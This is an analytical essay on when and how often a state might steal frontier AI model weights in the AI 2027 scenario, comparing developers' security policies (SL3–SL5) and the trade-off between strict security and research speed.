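In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders must decide in mid-2026 whether to steal OpenBrain's weights now or wait for a better model. Their hackers think they can steal the weights with the help of spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait until February 2027 and get Agent-2 instead of Agent-1. Russia is also trying to steal the model by then, but it has waited too long and hasn't put enough effort into infiltrating the right places.

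Agent-1 makes research on methods 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. If the thief's own models don't speed up its research, each month with Agent-1 adds half a month of human research, and each month with Agent-2 adds two. Suppose integration takes a month and only progress before the end of 2027 matters. Stealing Agent-1 at the start of July 2026 then gives the thief 17 months of use, which add 8.5 months of research. Stealing Agent-2 at the start of February 2027 gives only ten months of use but adds 20 months of research. If the July theft is certain to succeed, waiting is better as long as the February theft has more than about a 43% chance of success.

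The thief has less reason to wait if the decisive events are close. If only the 12 months from July 2026 matter, the earlier theft gains 5.5 months and the later one gains eight, so the later theft needs a 69% chance of success to match the earlier one.

A close follower has more reason to wait than this example suggests. If its own models already make its research 1.4 times as fast, stealing Agent-1 would add almost nothing, while stealing Agent-2 would still more than double its current speed.

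The choice also depends on whether the thief can steal twice. Suppose the thief has an 80% chance of getting Agent-2 if it hasn't stolen anything before. Waiting for Agent-2 then adds 16 months of research on average. Stealing Agent-1 first adds just as much if the thief still has a 50% chance of getting Agent-2 afterwards. The thief should wait only if the first theft would reduce its chance of getting Agent-2 to below 50%. If nobody notices the first theft, that chance doesn't fall, and the thief has no reason to wait.

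Banerjee mentions that a thief might have only "one chance", since developers would respond to a theft with stronger security. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances, because security is hard.

### One theft or several

China steals OpenBrain's weights only once in the scenario. In an online discussion, one reader called it naive to expect so few thefts from a state that already had insiders at the company and could also use distillation. A member of the scenario's team replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the decision to leave it out had been a toss-up. The team member gave two main reasons for the omission: OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower, and China had little to gain because it was only two or three months behind.

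The first reason is plausible, because after the theft OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast connections, so that copying Agent-3 would take more than three months. The second is weaker, because in the summer of 2027 two months of OpenBrain's progress are worth 20 to 50 months of human research, so another theft would still gain a lot.

A commenter on a draft of the scenario pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China most of them. The commenter now thought that China would probably have stolen a later model as well, partly because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models, which are harder to protect by limiting outgoing data.

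A thief who can keep stealing has a continuing supply of new models instead of one ageing copy. Suppose a thief is three months behind the public frontier and steals unreleased models that are four months ahead of it. For seven months after the theft, each copy is better than any model the thief could otherwise use. If integration takes one of those months, the thief can maintain that advantage by stealing a new model every six months. If the thief can steal only models that are already public, it needs a new one every two months.

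Repeated theft also stops the leader from rebuilding its lead. Suppose the thief does research at half the leader's pace because it has fewer chips. A year after a single theft, it is 6.5 months behind. If it steals a new copy every six months, it is never more than four months behind. Each new copy contains the results of research done on the leader's chips, so the thief benefits from hardware it could not buy. Chip controls therefore protect a lead much better after a single theft than under repeated theft.

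### What the developers' policies require

Strong security is expensive, so the leading developers have published policies that link it to what a model can do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, once a model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It recommends SL4, which should stop most ordinary state operations, for a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

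For models that greatly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends only SL2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It reasons that defenders can adapt to stolen hacking ability, and that the groups a model would help most with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. It thus considers research ability the most important to keep from thieves. It recommends only SL3 for models that merely speed up research, because it expects the speed-up to come from building models into a company's workflows, which a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get. This is a good argument about a competitor that is far behind, but one that is close behind already has similar workflows.

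Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI's own research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry.

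The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for how much a model can contribute to AI research. A model reaches the lower one when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the upper one when it can fully automate AI research, or when, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

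| Developer | Research ability that triggers the measure | Security | What the developer has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI progress is well above its historical rate because of the model | SL3 | A recommendation, which the company can replace with other security it judges adequate |
| Google DeepMind | The model can replace any of the company's teams working on AI capabilities | SL4 | The same, with the condition that the whole field must adopt it |
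| Anthropic | Models can replace all of its researchers, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | About SL4 | Ambitious security research and better logging, but not SL4 itself |
| OpenAI | The model is as useful as a good engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's own "High" standard | To meet that standard |
| OpenAI | The model fully automates research, or makes progress five times as fast | No standard yet | To stop further development until it has set one |

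Anthropic seems close to its threshold. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind's threshold is lower, so a model with that effect would probably already need SL3 security under it.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic recommends SL5, the level meant to stop a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. But China would probably mount that kind of operation to steal an automated researcher. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. SL4 might not be enough to support that argument.

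Some of the thresholds may also trigger protection too late. Google DeepMind's lower threshold applies once a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. The company can confirm this only after some months of use, during which a thief could steal the model. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this with alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the actual threshold. Anthropic's threshold can also apply earlier, since it covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

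### How binding the policies are

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

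Google DeepMind likewise says that its recommendations will help society much less unless the whole field follows them. It can accept weaker security for a model if competitors protect similar models no better. This makes some sense, because a thief who can choose between two equally good models will probably take the one that is easier to steal, so a developer does little for society by protecting its model far better than everyone else does. But if every developer waits for the others, none will improve its security.

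*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. The scores are for earlier versions of the policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists provisions for updates in 12 companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers can keep changing the rules.

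### How long SL5 would take

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, former Anthropic security employee Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. Research begun then might not finish until 2029. Ladish hoped it could go faster and thought the problem could be solved without new fundamental science. He estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 at the time.

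Dean is more optimistic and expects getting from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months if the government makes it a top priority. Respondents to polls at AI security workshops agreed somewhat that SL5 would need that kind of government help and more than six months. They agreed more strongly that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

It isn't clear what SL5 requires. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures could keep out any attacker, while others thought no measures would do much to stop the strongest states. Past thefts lend the pessimists some support. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs China partly obtained even though the United States had strong reasons to protect them and had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone.

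Little information is public about security in 2026 beyond some developers' commitments to SL3. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, doesn't seem to think his company's security work is finished. He said the company could delay its next model further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

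These estimates leave very little time if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely. A 12-month effort to get from SL3 to SL5 had to begin in mid-2026 to finish by mid-2027, and one that begins in December 2026 will finish in December 2027. If SL5 takes several years, developers will have to protect such a model with weaker security or train it later.

Weaker protection would still help. SL4 could keep out all but the few most capable states, and those states might try to stop the model from spreading further. It could also make a theft take them months, and at the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a model would fall far in rank among models in that time.

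### What strict security costs

Strict security slows research. Fewer people can use the newest models, researchers wait for approval before they run experiments, and teams share fewer results. Safety research may suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the most capable models in many different ways. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget.

A stolen model also becomes obsolete more slowly when the leader slows down. The earlier example, with a leader at pace three and a follower six months behind, roughly illustrates the trade-off between security and speed. Without a theft, the leader is ten months ahead after a year. If a theft raises the follower's pace to 1.5, that lead is only 6.5 months. If strict security prevents the theft but slows the leader by a fifth, the lead is 9.5 months.

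In this case, security shortens the lead by half a month and prevents a theft that would shorten it by 3.5 months. It is worthwhile if the chance of a theft without it is greater than one in seven. If security halved the leader's pace, it would shorten the lead by two months, and the chance of theft would have to be above 57%. So security that slows research a little is easy to justify, but a developer should be much more careful about measures that slow it a lot.

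Strict security after a theft is harder to justify by this measure. If it slows the leader's progress by a fifth, the lead after a year falls from 6.5 months to 5.1. But if the thief would otherwise steal again after six months, the lead without strict security would be only 3.5 months, so preventing the second theft is still worth the slowdown.

Restricting access may do less harm as AI does more of the research. Dean expects the number of OpenBrain employees with broad access to its latest methods to drop from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 100 at the end of 2027. Such a cut would cripple a company whose people do most of the research, but would do much less harm to one that relies on thousands of copies of a model inside the same secure network.

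A company that slows down to improve security may lose its place to an American competitor. It also pays for the security, although much of the benefit goes to the country. A government could reduce these disadvantages by requiring the same security from every leading developer or by paying for part of it.

### If the frontier slows down

The argument that stolen weights lose value assumes that developers keep building better models. If they stop, a stolen copy of the best model remains the best. This is an inference from how the window of advantage works, not a published estimate, and it depends on which developers stop.

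If one company pauses, its competitors continue to release better models, and the copy loses value almost as fast as before. If all the leading American developers pause, the copy keeps its rank against their models. But the window of advantage depends on the thief's alternatives, such as Chinese open-weight models, whose developers may not pause. We can add this to the earlier formula:

window of advantage = P + u − d + f × s

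Here s is the length of the pause in months, and the pause delays the thief's alternatives by a fraction f of that time. Without a pause, the window is six months for the thief who is three months behind the public frontier and steals a model four months ahead of it. Suppose American developers pause for a year, starting on the day of the theft. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the window is still six months. If they slow to half speed because they have fewer new American models to learn from, it grows to 12 months. If they stop as well, it grows to 18 months.

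The six-week training delay that Amodei announced matters little here, since by Lifland's estimate it sets back dangerous abilities by only two to three days. Even if every alternative to the stolen model were delayed just as long, the stolen model would stay ahead for at most three extra days.

A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model for research could matter more, because the model can be stolen during the wait and a thief has no reason to follow the rule. Suppose a thief copies the model on the day its training ends and needs a month to get it working. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the thief starts using it for research about two weeks after Anthropic does. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the thief starts one to two months before the developer. A long wait is therefore safe only if the developer can protect the model throughout.

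The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether it comes before or after a theft. A developer that delays training until its security improves avoids creating a more valuable target too early. But if a thief already has the developer's best model, the delay gives the thief more time to use and build on it. The developer may not know whether its model has been stolen, because a state would try to keep its theft secret.

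A slowdown also gives a thief less reason to wait. Suppose a slowdown in the *AI 2027* example postpones both Agent-2 and the end of the period that matters by six months. Stealing Agent-1 at once then adds 11.5 months of research instead of 8.5, while waiting for Agent-2 still adds 20. Waiting is the better choice only if the later theft has at least a 58% chance of success, up from 43%, and OpenBrain has six more months to strengthen its defences. A developer that announces a pause to improve its security may therefore face the greatest risk of theft at the start, before the new defences are ready.
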